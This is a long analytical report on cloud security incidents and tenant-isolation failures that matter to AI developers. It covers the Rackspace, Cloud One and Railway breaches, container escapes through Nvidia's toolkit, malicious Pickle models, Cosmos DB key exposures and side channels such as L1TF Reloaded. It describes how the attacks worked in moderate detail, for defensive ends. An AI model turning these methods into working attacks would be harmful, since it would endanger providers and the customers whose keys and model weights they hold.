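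CloudNordic had two backups, which would have protected customers if a disk had failed or an employee had deleted a file by mistake. But both were reachable from the network that ran the servers, so an attacker who controlled that network could destroy the originals and the copies together. A third copy on disconnected disks would probably have saved most of the data, though not the most recent changes. So would storage that prevents anyone, including administrators, from altering or deleting a file before a set date, provided that the attackers could not reach the system that enforces the rule.

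Keeping the management network separate could have stopped the attack earlier. CloudNordic had kept the infected servers off that network until the move, when a wiring mistake connected them to it. A provider can guard against such mistakes by treating its internal network as hostile, so that a server connected to the wrong network still can't control the others. Requiring a separate login with two-factor authentication for the backups might also have kept the attackers out of them.

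Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, told ITPro that many customers choose cloud services because they expect the provider to take care of security and backups. Under shared responsibility, customers are usually responsible for their own data, and even backups bought from the provider are little protection against this kind of attack if one administrator's login can erase both copies. For an AI developer, keeping finished weights with a second company costs very little compared with training the model again, but that company must also be trustworthy.

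### Rackspace's hosted email

On 2 December 2022, eight months before the attack on CloudNordic, ransomware shut down Hosted Exchange, an email service at the hosting company Rackspace. The service ran Microsoft's email software on Rackspace's own servers. Four days later, Rackspace (2022) announced that it had isolated the Hosted Exchange systems as soon as it detected the incident, and that it believed its other products were unaffected.

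Tech Monitor's *Rackspace ransomware attack investigation unlikely to satisfy angry customers* reports that about 30,000 customers lost their email, most of them for weeks. It also says that a regulatory filing put the affected group at less than 1% of Rackspace's customers, which would mean that Rackspace had more than three million. BTW Media's *Rackspace Hosted Exchange turned email hosting into a continuity liability test* instead cites the company's December filing as saying that the service brought in about 1% of revenue, which seems more likely. Most of the customers were small and medium businesses that used email for invoices, legal deadlines and patients' appointments. A service can therefore be a very small part of a provider's business and still be essential to the people who rent it.

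Rackspace's investigation found that a gang called Play had used one customer's email login to get into a company server, exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's software. The gang didn't need an administrator's account to start. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by ThreatDown, had warned that when many customers share a group of Exchange servers, one compromised account can compromise them all. He suspected two related flaws, and the investigation later identified a different one, but his warning about shared servers still applied. A customer with a strong password depended on every other customer having one too, or on Rackspace keeping the software up to date.

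Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw in November, before the attack, but Rackspace called it a zero-day, which means a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Beaumont found that a few days before Rackspace disclosed the incident, one of its server groups was still running a version from August. Rackspace objected that Microsoft had described the flaw as a way to gain extra privileges, not as a way to run programs on the server remotely. The complaint is partly fair, because administrators use such descriptions to help decide which updates to install first, but it doesn't fully explain why the servers were three months behind.

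The theft was much smaller than the disruption. The security firm CrowdStrike investigated and found that the attackers had accessed 27 mailbox files. Rackspace told customers that their data was safe if it had not contacted them directly. MyJoyOnline reported that the stolen data was not on the website where Play publishes victims' files, and that it was unclear whether Rackspace had paid a ransom. Data may be missing from such a site because the victim paid, the gang is still negotiating, or the gang has nothing worth publishing.

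In its report on the investigation, Rackspace said it had made old mail available to more than half of the affected customers, and that fewer than 5% of those had downloaded it. It concluded that many of them had other copies or didn't need the old messages. Some certainly had copies, since email programs often keep mail on the user's own computer, but others may have given up on their archives after weeks without them. Even when a backup survives, restoring it can take too long. A business that needs its recent orders to operate gains little from getting them back a month later, and an AI developer that serves customers from a single provider would have the same problem.

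Rackspace never rebuilt the service. It had already planned to move its customers to Microsoft 365, which Microsoft runs itself, and the attack brought the move forward. Proteus Cyber's *Rackspace's costs to deal with ransomware attack top $10 million* reports that the incident cost the company more than $10 million, much of which it expected insurance to cover. In May 2023 a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action by 37 plaintiffs who had lost access to email and data. Rackspace fared better than many of its customers, partly because it had kept Hosted Exchange separate from the rest of its business, but customers within the service had no comparable separation from each other.

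In early 2023, a ransomware campaign called ESXiArgs targeted hypervisors, the software that runs a server's virtual machines. Attackers who control a hypervisor can stop all of its virtual machines by encrypting their disk files, without entering any of them. The campaign was linked to a flaw that VMware, the hypervisor's maker, had announced in February 2021. In its response, Rackspace told customers that its standard design kept hypervisors and their management software off the public internet. This is a good basic precaution, but it would not have protected CloudNordic, where the infected servers were already inside the company's network.

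### Rackspace Spot

Rackspace suffered a different kind of break-in on 17 November 2026, at Spot, a service that sold computing power by auction. Spot advertised savings of up to 90% to customers who could tolerate interruptions. It ran their applications with Kubernetes, a program that starts containers across a group of servers, called a cluster, and keeps them running. Kubernetes also has a store for passwords and keys, called Secrets, which serves much the same purpose as environment variables.

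The intruders had access for nearly 22 hours, from 00:20 to 22:00 UTC, according to the customer notice described in Infobae's *Atacantes entraron a la nube de Rackspace con credenciales filtradas* (2026). They used leaked credentials to pose as legitimate users in some customers' organisations, which let them run their own programs in the customers' clusters, list the servers and disks, and read the Secrets. They could also have taken the tokens those users held for controlling Spot. A developer could also have lost model weights stored with another provider if the key to that storage was among the Secrets. Rackspace advised customers to check the logs of their databases, code repositories, cloud storage and outside services from 17 November on.

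Rackspace learned of the intrusion only on 18 November, from a customer. A customer was also the first to notice the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft. The intruders at Spot made detection easier by starting programs inside customers' clusters, where a careful customer might notice them. Customers would have had less to notice if the intruders had only read the Secrets.

On 20 November, Sirish Raghuram, a founder of Platform9, which built Spot with Rackspace, said someone had used a compromised credential to get into an observability system, which collects measurements and logs to show whether servers are working. He called it a critical mistake by the companies, according to IT Masters Mag's *Rackspace cierra Spot Cloud tras brecha de seguridad*. Monitoring systems attract attackers because they connect to everything they monitor, and their owners may see them as harmless tools for reading charts.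 TechRadar's *Rackspace internal systems hit by security threat, customer data exposed* reported an earlier incident in which intruders used a flaw in software bundled with a monitoring dashboard to see some of Rackspace's customer information. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, lists monitoring dashboards among the exposed services through which attackers often enter cloud systems.

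A monitoring system does not need permission to act as a customer. If Spot's had only been allowed to read measurements, someone who stole its credential might have learned little more than how busy the servers were. The European Commission had also given Trivy too much access. Backups would not have helped the people whose Secrets the intruders read, because they needed new passwords and keys.

Rackspace revoked the affected tokens, removed the intruders' programs and changed the platform's own keys. But Spot's management console was down until 21 November, so for a time customers couldn't manage their clusters or change credentials stored there. Raghuram said the company had deliberately shut off access while it secured the systems. This was probably the right decision, since an open console might have let the intruders return, but it meant customers had to wait days to finish replacing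 their credentials, which was most urgent in the first hours.

On 24 November Rackspace announced that it would close Spot. TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026) reports that customers have until 5pm Central Time on 8 December to move their data, after which Rackspace will terminate anything still running. The company has not explained why it is closing the service. Some customers have asked it to reconsider, saying they would pay more to keep Spot. Zeabur, an AI hosting platform, is also closing by 31 December after two breaches, according to Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026).

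Nobody had claimed responsibility for the Spot attack by 25 November, and the stolen data had not appeared for sale. There are no reports of a ransom demand or of the intruders erasing anything. Rackspace has confirmed that the attack affected several customers but has not said how many, or whether the intruders copied files as well as credentials. Customers who do not move out in time will still lose their data, by Rackspace's own decision. A developer may therefore need a copy elsewhere within two weeks, even after a break-in that deletes nothing.

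### The US Air Force's Cloud One

Cloud One is a computing platform that the US Air Force began in 2017. It combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force’s $1.4B ‘Cloud One’ Contract* reports that roughly 1,300 military offices and programmes buy services through it. They include an air defence system that gathers radar data from across North America and an app for the medical records of military dogs. Like the European Commission's web hosting service, Cloud One buys services from hyperscalers and provides them to its own users.

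In *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, published on 27 November, Stone and Satter (2026) cited three anonymous sources who told Reuters that hackers had broken into the platform. One source said the intruders had exploited a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote. In theory, they could have used it to check the condition of military aircraft or track spare parts. Reuters could not establish whether they did this, who they were or whether they had stolen any data. None of the reporting attributes the breach to the four hyperscalers' own systems.

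A second, much less alarming account comes from a person familiar with the incident, who told the Associated Press that the break-in happened in early 2026, was a minor nuisance and affected no classified or mission-critical systems. Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) adds that the military's Cyber Defense Command has dealt with the threat, but that two White House councils are still involved in the investigation. The Air Force will not comment on specific systems. A Pentagon official, Ryan McArthur, said in early December that officials were working on the issues and that the news came from a leak, according to UA.News' *Reported breach of Cloud One draws attention to zero trust*. His remarks do not confirm the breach, but they suggest it was real.

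Both accounts could be accurate. Intruders may have reached the control plane and done little with it, or read data without disrupting operations. The most worrying possibility is that they had access for more than half a year. Reuters' sources said the breach was discovered within about a month of the Reuters report, during work to upgrade the system, so access could have lasted that long if the break-in happened in early 2026. But the UA.News summary says only that contractors found the breach "earlier this year", so the gap may have been shorter.

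There are no reports of erased data or a ransom demand. The known disruption came from the military's response. According to Reuters' sources, the military paused the move of office applications to Cloud One, blocked updates to applications already there and took away some users' administrator rights. The block kept staff from installing fixes while software makers were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws. As at Spot, containing a break-in at the control plane temporarily took away tools that customers needed to protect themselves.

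Using four clouds was not much protection against this kind of attack. Having several helps when one provider has an outage, because the Air Force can in principle run applications on another. But if one control plane can manage machines in all four, an intruder who gets into it doesn't have to break into each provider separately. How far Cloud One's control plane reached into each cloud is not public. An organisation that uses several providers for safety gets the full benefit only if it also keeps separate administrator accounts for each, which makes daily work slower and more expensive.

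Cloud One already used zero trust, an approach in which being inside a network gives a person or program no special rights and the system checks whether each request is allowed. By September 2027, all US military services must meet a baseline zero trust standard that covers 91 areas of activity. In *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, Bernstein (2026) reports that experts see zero trust as a goal that keeps changing and is never fully reached. The approach would have helped CloudNordic, where a connection to the internal network gave the attackers most of the access they needed. It gives less protection when the flaw is in the control plane itself, because the software that carries out approved requests may then carry out an intruder's too.

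In 2023 Cloud One's leaders claimed a "100% success rate" against what they estimated were about 10 million attempted break-ins a year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked*. That rate can include only the attempts that defenders noticed. Cloud One also hosts ELICSAR, a database that Air Force security teams search for signs of hackers. There are no reports that the intruders touched it, but someone who controls the underlying platform might be able to alter or delete evidence of their own intrusion. Investigators can rule out such tampering more easily if they have a second copy of the logs in a system that Cloud One's administrators cannot change.

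## How the barriers between customers fail

An attacker can try to reach other customers' machines at a compute provider by first renting one there. Isolation should keep customers' machines apart, but it can fail in three ways. The attacker's program can escape from its container or virtual machine. A managed service that many tenants share, such as a database, can give one tenant the keys to another's data. Secrets can also leak through a shared processor or memory chip without any program escaping. Almost all the public evidence comes from security researchers who tested these attacks, often with the provider's knowledge, and only a few cases involve criminals.

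### Escapes from containers and the Nvidia toolkit

Containers on the same machine share a kernel, which accepts several hundred kinds of request from them. A mistake in handling any of these may let a program escape its container. A virtual machine relies on the hypervisor for much less, so an attacker inside it has fewer places to look for a mistake. People have found escapes from virtual machines too, but they are rarer and usually take more skill.

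AI services add another weak point. An ordinary container can't use a GPU, so most providers connect the two with the Nvidia Container Toolkit, software that runs on the server with high privileges. A flaw in the toolkit can therefore affect many providers at once, however carefully each has written its own software.

Researchers at the security company Wiz have found two such flaws. In the one they reported in 2024, CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked that each file location on a list was inside the container, then connected them one at a time. Connecting the first could change where the second led, so a container that had passed the check could gain access to all of the server's files.

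The 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the server with full administrator rights. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, which is the package of files the customer supplies. One of those settings could make the helper load the customer's code. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and says three lines in the file that builds the image were enough to exploit it. Wiz reported the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July.

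The danger is greatest where a platform runs different customers' containers on the same GPU server, because anyone who controls that server can read every customer's model weights. A developer with a server to itself is not exposed to other customers in this way, but can still lose everything on the server by running a container image that an attacker has tampered with.

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a 2025 conference talk by Ben-Sasson and Riancho, describes trying the earlier flaw on real platforms. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, they escaped from their container and found credentials on the server for its Kubernetes cluster. Those credentials extended their access from one server to more than 700, and they say the data within reach included customers' models, source code and secrets. Platforms can't prevent every escape, but they can limit what an intruder finds on the server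 afterwards.

### Uploaded models that run as programs

Hugging Face hosts a large public collection of AI models and runs models for its users. In 2024 Wiz uploaded a model that contained hidden instructions. Many models come in a Python file format called Pickle, which can contain program code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. Hugging Face scanned for such code and marked suspicious files as dangerous, but still ran them because many honest developers used the format.

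Wiz's code ran in a container on servers rented from AWS and could reach the server's metadata service, the same kind of service from which Paige Thompson got the credentials of Capital One's machine. The researchers used it to get the server's credentials, which gave them a role with more access to the cluster. They could then read secrets that might have led to other customers' private models. Wiz called the setting that allowed this a common misconfiguration or insecure default, and recommended using AWS's newer metadata service with a limit that keeps containers from reaching it.

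Wiz also tested Spaces, where Hugging Face's users publish small AI applications. The environment that ran finished applications was well isolated, so the researchers put their code in the build step, when the platform assembles an application from the customer's files. That step was connected to an internal store of container images, where the researchers could overwrite other customers' applications. An attacker could have planted code in a popular application and waited for the platform to run it. Criminals exploited the same kind of weakness in October 2026, when they broke out of the build system at Railway.

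At Replicate, another AI hosting platform, Wiz got into the queue that held customers' requests to models. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers' container shared a network connection with one of the platform's own containers, which had an open, unencrypted link to the queue's database. The researchers had no password for the database, but they could insert their own commands into the link once the platform's container had logged in. They redirected a request and its answer to their own server, and showed that they could change the answer. They did this only to a second account that they controlled, so the test doesn't show that any customer lost data. Replicate fixed the problem. Wiz later used the earlier of the two Nvidia flaws, CVE-2024-0132, to get into Replicate's queue again, this time with a password found on the server.

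The most complete takeover was at SAP, the German business software company, whose AI Core service trains and runs models for corporate customers. SAP blocked most of the dangerous settings Wiz tried, and a network filter kept Wiz's container away from internal systems. But SAP had overlooked a setting that let the container run under the filter's identity, which the filter did not restrict. According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, several internal systems behind the filter required no password. Six file stores held code and training data, sorted by customer. An administration program accepted commands from anyone on the network, and Wiz used it to become an administrator of the whole cluster. Wiz could then read the keys customers had stored for their accounts at AWS, Azure and elsewhere.

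SAP fixed the first vulnerability in about three weeks. Twelve days later, Wiz bypassed the fix using two new vulnerabilities, and SAP did not finish the repairs until May 2024, almost four months after the first report. Like CloudNordic, SAP had trusted its internal network too much, so one mistake at the network's edge exposed everything inside.

Wiz argues that AI services are especially prone to isolation failures because running a customer's model means running the customer's code. Every company that rents out servers also runs customers' code, so the more likely reason is that AI services used weaker barriers. The hyperscalers have long assumed that customers may be hostile and give each one a virtual machine. The younger AI platforms often relied on containers to isolate model files, which many people still thought of as data.

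### ChaosDB, and the same database five years later

If a managed service holds the keys to every customer's data, a customer who obtains those keys can reach other customers' data without escaping from its own environment. Azure Cosmos DB is a database that Microsoft runs for many large companies. Each account has a primary key that lets its holder read, change and delete everything in the account. In 2019 Microsoft added Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing short programs and charting data, and in February 2021 it began turning the tool on for every new account.

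In August 2021, two Wiz researchers opened a notebook on their own account. The notebook mistakenly ran code in one of its programming languages with administrator rights. The firewall rules meant to confine the notebook were inside the same container, so the researchers could delete them. They then requested certificates from a management service on the underlying machine, expecting one, and received 25 with their private keys. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB explained*, the certificates let the researchers list more than 500 customers' database instances in one regional cluster and decrypt the primary keys. One certificate also gave access over the public internet to the cluster's management systems in several other regions.

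The customers had made no mistake, and many had never used the notebook. Microsoft disabled it within 48 hours of the report and paid the researchers $40,000. Wiz's *ChaosDB* reports that Microsoft told more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers to replace their keys. These were only the customers whose keys could have leaked during the researchers' week of work, but Wiz believed the vulnerability had been open for months, possibly years.

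Microsoft's *Update on Vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) says that nobody, including the researchers, accessed customer data through the flaw. Microsoft searched its records for similar past activity and found none. Outsiders could not repeat that search, and a primary key works until its owner replaces it. Telling every exposed customer to change keys would have caused some inconvenience, but it would have protected them even if Microsoft's search had missed something.

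Wiz returned to the same database and, in July 2026, disclosed a worse problem. Customers could query Cosmos DB in a language called Gremlin. A gateway program shared by many tenants translated the queries into code and ran it under restrictions. The researchers got past the restrictions and took over the gateway, which had access to a signing key that could fetch the primary key of any Cosmos DB account in any region. According to Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, the signing key also opened a directory of accounts, so an attacker could have looked up a particular company and then opened its databases. Accounts that their owners had cut off from the public internet were exposed too, because the gateway enforced that separation.

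Microsoft's own services, including Entra ID, Teams and Copilot, store data in Cosmos DB, so an attacker might have been able to move from the database into them. Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours of the report in November 2025, but did not finish removing the master key from the design until July 2026. It found no sign in its access logs that anyone else had used the flaw.

ChaosDB and CosmosEscape began with different bugs, but in both cases customer-written code ran close to a key that worked for many customers' accounts. The flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema found in Entra ID had an equally wide reach. Wiz recommends putting at least one strong barrier tightly around any code a customer can run, and keeping powerful credentials outside it. This would not prevent another bug in a query language, but an attacker who exploited one would find little to steal inside the barrier.

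### Secrets that leak through a shared processor

A side channel is a way to learn a secret from a program's effects, such as how long it takes to run. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that compares a guess with a secret, character by character, and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to reject, so someone who measures the time can work out the secret one character at a time. Customers on the same processor share its caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. By timing its own reads, one customer's program can tell which parts of a cache another customer's program has been using.

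Ristenpart and colleagues brought this problem to public attention in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009). They mapped the internal network addresses of Amazon's cloud to guess where a chosen target was running, then rented virtual machines until one landed on the same server. An attempt cost a few dollars and had about a 40% chance of success. From there, they could use the shared cache to estimate how busy the target was. They could not read its memory, and for years many people regarded side channels in the cloud as a curiosity.

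In January 2018 researchers disclosed flaws that revealed much more. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts running them before checking whether they are allowed. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. One such flaw, L1TF, affects older Intel processors. It lets a virtual machine read whatever is in the smallest cache of a core (one of a processor's independent calculating units), including data that belongs to someone else. Replacing all the processors would have been very expensive, so providers instead cleared the cache at certain moments before handing a core back to a customer's machine, and stopped different customers' machines from using one core at the same time. L1TF still worked, but the cache no longer held other customers' data.

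*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes a way to put the neighbour's data back in the cache. It uses a very common pattern in the hypervisor's code that can make the processor fetch data from the wrong place while it is guessing ahead. By itself this is harmless, because the attacker can't see data in the cache. But in an attack called L1TF Reloaded, one half of the attacker's virtual machine triggers the fetch while the other half, running on the same core, reads the cache with L1TF. Google had tried to remove such patterns from this hypervisor in 2020 but missed at least one.

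The researchers tested the attack on Google Cloud and AWS with the companies' permission, using ordinary customer accounts and no inside information. They tried to steal the private key of a web server running in another of their own virtual machines. On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts succeeded, taking 14.2 hours on average. Most of that time was spent finding a starting point in the server's memory, which took between half an hour and three days. The attack read about one byte a second and got roughly half of the bytes wrong, so the results had to be checked. A web server's key is easy to check because it is built from two large prime numbers, and a misread number will almost certainly not be prime. Ten more attempts on a server full of other heavy workloads all succeeded, in about the same time.

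On AWS, the same method read some of the hypervisor's own data but no customer data. AWS removes customers' memory from the hypervisor's address space, the range of memory its code can refer to, so an attacker can't make the hypervisor fetch it. Google introduced a related defence after the report and paid a reward of more than $150,000, the largest its cloud programme had given. Both companies have also fixed the specific piece of code that the method exploited. Newer processors are not vulnerable to L1TF, but the researchers estimated that 4 of AWS's 10 Intel-based types of general-purpose machine, and 4 of Google's 20, might still run on affected processors.

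The attack is much better suited to stealing keys than models. At one byte a second, copying the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model would take more than 4,000 years. The weights of a running model are also mostly in GPU memory, which L1TF does not reach. Copying a 40-character password takes minutes once the attacker has found it. If that password opens the storage where a developer keeps the weights, the attacker can download them at full speed.

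VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, works on newer processors. It exploits how a processor predicts its next instruction, and targets QEMU, a program on the server that imitates disks and other devices for a virtual machine. SecurityWeek reports that the attack read 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor and extracted a disk encryption key within about 18 minutes. It worked with the software's default settings. The bytes it read were 98.7% accurate, but the whole attack succeeded only 43% of the time, according to SC Media.

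Each virtual machine normally has its own QEMU process, so the attack mainly leaks whatever the provider keeps in that process, not a neighbour's memory. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection (Spectre-BTI) Attack Primitives on CPUs*, names AMD's Zen 1 to 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake processors. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists several more Intel generations, including recent ones. Clearing the processor's stored predictions at the right moments prevents the attack with little loss of speed. Kaspersky, a security company, considers a real attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because AMD's memory encryption for virtual machines gives extra protection.

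Research on GPU memory is more recent. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear a small working memory between programs. A second program on the same GPU could read enough of the leftover data to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. Nvidia's chips, which most AI providers rent out, were not affected.

*GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto, describes a successful attack on the memory of an Nvidia card. They read certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows changed value, and one changed bit could cut an image recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to under 1%. The attack damages a model's weights but does not reveal them. It works only if the attacker and victim share a GPU, and turning on the card's optional error correction stops it. The researchers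 saw no changed bits on the A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory.

### Containers, virtual machines and whole servers

Renting a larger unit removes neighbours from the machine, but not from the rest of the provider's business.

| What the developer rents | What it shares with other tenants | Failures that researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| A container on a shared server | Kernel, GPU software, processor and memory | Escapes through Nvidia's toolkit; access to other customers' secrets at AI platforms |
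| A virtual machine on a shared server | Hypervisor, processor and memory | L1TF Reloaded on Google Cloud |
| A dedicated server | Control plane, network and managed services | ChaosDB and CosmosEscape, if the developer also uses the shared database |

AWS and Google told the L1TF Reloaded researchers that their dedicated servers use the same hardware and software as shared ones and differ only in whose virtual machines run on them. A dedicated server is no harder to break into, but an attacker who is only another customer can't get a virtual machine on it. Developers who train large models usually fill whole servers anyway, so they already have this protection. Those who run a small model on a hosting platform often share a server, and they may not know which barrier the platform uses between customers. Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise platforms not to rely on containers alone but to add virtual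 machines or gVisor, software that handles most of a container's requests itself so that few reach the server's kernel.

AWS says its Nitro System is designed to keep the hypervisor small. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, separate cards with their own processors handle storage, networking and the commands that create or change machines. A security chip guards the server's low-level software. In a presentation, AWS (2026) also says that there is no mechanism for any person or system to log in to these servers or read customers' memory. If so, an intruder could not use a stolen staff account to log in to them.

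These descriptions come from the company selling the product, but L1TF Reloaded tested part of them from outside. Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that the attack put no customer's data at risk on Nitro, and the results from VUSec, the group behind the research, supported this. VUSec praised Amazon and Google for allowing the work and warned that providers with closed policies probably put their users at more risk. Both companies had given the group free computing time, so its praise calls for some caution, but it still published a result that was embarrassing for Google. No comparable test of a neocloud's isolation appears in this research, and VUSec thinks other providers could also be vulnerable.

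### Why so few attacks are known

The difficulty of attacking through processors explains fairly well why there are no known cases. L1TF Reloaded took specialists months to develop, and they skipped a hard step by placing attacker and victim on the same server themselves. An attacker who would accept any victim could rent a machine and see who else was on the same server. An attacker targeting a particular AI developer would first have to find its server among a very large number of others, and the method that worked in 2009 may not work now.

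It explains much less about the other routes. Wiz called ChaosDB trivial to exploit, and exploiting the Nvidia flaw took three lines of code. Such flaws took skill to find but little to use once they were public, and some platforms are slow to update. Finding them may be getting easier, since an early version of Atlas, Wiz's AI system for discovering vulnerabilities, helped with CosmosEscape.

Stolen credentials are probably the main reason criminals have not bothered with attacks on processor caches. The thieves who robbed Snowflake's customers logged in with old passwords, and the intruders at Rackspace Spot used leaked ones. With a working password, a criminal can take everything it gives access to in an afternoon. Spies have more patience for complex attacks, but Storm-0558 succeeded with a single signing key.

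Some attacks may also have gone undetected. Over several months of experiments, neither AWS's nor Google's monitoring detected L1TF Reloaded, although Google had been watching for certain attacks of this type since 2018. Ordinary logs don't record what the attack makes the processor do. If a state used a similar attack to steal one key and then logged in with it, investigators would probably classify the case as another stolen credential.

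This is less plausible for containers and databases, where an intruder has to start programs, open connections or request keys, and a provider with good records can look for those actions afterwards. The records have limits, though. In the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), CISA lists no known exploitation of the 2025 Nvidia flaw, but it made that assessment on 18 July 2025, three days after Nvidia's bulletin. TechTarget reports that Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in Spaces in June 2024 and had to reset keys and tokens. This was about two months after Wiz published its research, but nothing public connects the two.

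Wiz sells cloud security products and benefits when customers worry about isolation, but the providers confirmed and fixed the flaws it reported. It is hard to know how often someone else found those flaws first. For now, a developer has more reason to fear a stolen key than an attack by another customer, except on platforms that run strangers' code in containers on shared servers. The break-in at Railway, one such platform, showed that criminals will use a way out of a container when they find one.

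## The October 2026 attacks on AI hosting platforms

In October 2026, intruders broke into a series of companies that host AI applications or supply tools for building them, and looked for the keys that customers had stored there. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a Wiz report dated 30 October, named nine companies that had disclosed incidents that month: Fireworks AI, Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. By 7 November, according to Infobae, Wiz had added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev, Chainstack, kernel.sh and Blacksmith, and had noted unconfirmed talk on social media of an attack on RunPod. iTnews put the total at 15 around 11 November. The break-in at Rackspace Spot came about a week later.

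The list covers several kinds of business, including OpenCode, a coding tool, and Chainstack, which runs servers for blockchain companies. It includes only disclosed attacks, so it leaves out any platform that has not noticed its intruder or has kept quiet. Unauthorised activity at Brev began on 4 October, but Wiz could not add it until 2 November. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) shows that others in the security industry use the name "Black October" for a much wider rise in hacking that month.

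Wiz found no flaw or software that linked the attacks. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning blamed stolen credentials, Railway a weakness in its build system, Warp an outside supplier, and OpenCode one of its own old systems. According to the public reports, the attacks all targeted environment variables, especially those containing API keys for AI models. An API key is a credential that lets a program use a service at the key owner's expense.

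Nobody has established that one group was responsible. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of many AI agents working together, but different attackers can use similar tools. A market for stolen AI keys could also explain the pattern, since it gives unrelated thieves the same reason to attack the same kind of company.

### Railway's build machines

Railway, an American company, runs applications for developers who don't want to manage servers. It builds a container image from a developer's code and starts the container. An application that uses another company's AI model needs an API key, which developers usually store with Railway as an environment variable.

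According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the company ran several customers' builds on the same virtual machine and relied on barriers inside that machine to keep them apart. At 06:50 UTC on 20 October, the attacker began probing these barriers. At 07:28, they used a previously unknown flaw to get partly out of a build and read some of the virtual machine's own files. One of these files held a credential that the build machines used to identify themselves to other Railway systems. Wiz had shown at Hugging Face in 2024 that the build step can be the weak point of a platform that isolates finished applications well.

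The credential should have worked only for tasks such as uploading finished images, and the attacker's first attempts to use it elsewhere failed. But Temporal, the program that scheduled Railway's builds, accepted it as coming from a trusted system. Temporal kept a history of each build, including the environment variables it used. According to iTnews, the attacker gained access to the histories of 353 builds.

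One of those builds was for Railway's support website, which the company runs on its own platform and builds from a repository that also contains the code for many of its other services. The stolen credential could fetch saved copies of the code behind a build, so the attacker used it to copy the whole repository. After Operation Aurora, people worried that the thieves would search Google's login code for weaknesses. The Railway attacker searched the copied code and found weaknesses within about a day.

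Railway's own monitoring caught the intrusion, whereas outsiders alerted Capital One and Rackspace Spot to theirs. At 13:58, six and a half hours after the first exploit, an alert about unusual requests to the store of finished images reached the engineer on duty, who traced them to the stolen credential and then to the build it came from. Railway stopped all builds at 17:03, fixed the flaw, and replaced the credential at 17:28. It then let customers build again, believing it had closed the route and not yet knowing that the attacker had its source code.

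### From source code to customers' keys

The attacker used the code to find a mistake in the deployment pipeline, which puts new versions of Railway's software into service. iTnews describes it as a misconfigured identity binding. Such a binding lets one system act under another's identity without a password, so one that is too broad lets the wrong system do so. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the attacker used the mistake to get temporary cloud credentials. These credentials gave the attacker access to other internal systems, including a machine that held the means to decrypt customers' environment variables.

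Railway had encrypted the variables in its database, which would have protected them from a thief who copied only the database. But an application needs its keys in readable form, so some part of the platform must be able to decrypt them. Encrypted model weights have the same weakness on ordinary machines.

Railway stopped builds again at 07:22 on 21 October and removed the attacker at 09:24, almost 26 hours after the first exploit. That evening it cancelled every user's session and tokens. Builds were working again for all customers by 22:49 on 22 October.

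The order of events suggests that the larger theft came after the first repair, by which time Railway had known about the intruder for hours. Replacing the build credential was necessary, but the attacker still had whatever they had already copied with it. A company in this position could assume that an intruder has copied everything the stolen credential could read, and keep builds disabled until it has checked. This would mean a longer outage for every customer, usually to guard against a theft that had not happened.

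### What Railway knows and what it suspects

Railway says the attacker obtained and decrypted variables for at most 1.85% of its workspaces, the areas where customers keep their projects. That is about 100,000 workspaces, though Railway has not confirmed a theft from each one. The attacker also took tokens for the linked accounts of 1,852 users, including accounts at GitHub, where many developers keep their code. Railway found no evidence that the attacker downloaded customers' code repositories or got into their databases, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Railway estimates that the thieves or their customers used about $740,000 worth of AI services with the stolen keys.

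There is good evidence that the attacker wanted keys for AI providers. Railway's database logs recorded searches for variables whose names matched those of such keys, and the attacker favoured customers who had stored many variables. Inc. Russia reports that some attempts also targeted cloud platforms, databases and payment systems. Read and McCarthy mention an allegation on social media that someone used keys stored at Railway to steal about $371,000 in cryptocurrency, but nobody has independently verified it.

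Railway knows much less about what happened to the keys afterwards. It believes the attacker meant to sell them to resellers for distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. TechRadar reports that the keys were used for coding agents and AI training pipelines. The training fits Railway's theory, but ordinary customers of a cheap resale service would also want to use the keys for coding. Railway has not established whether the attacker ran any of the resale services.

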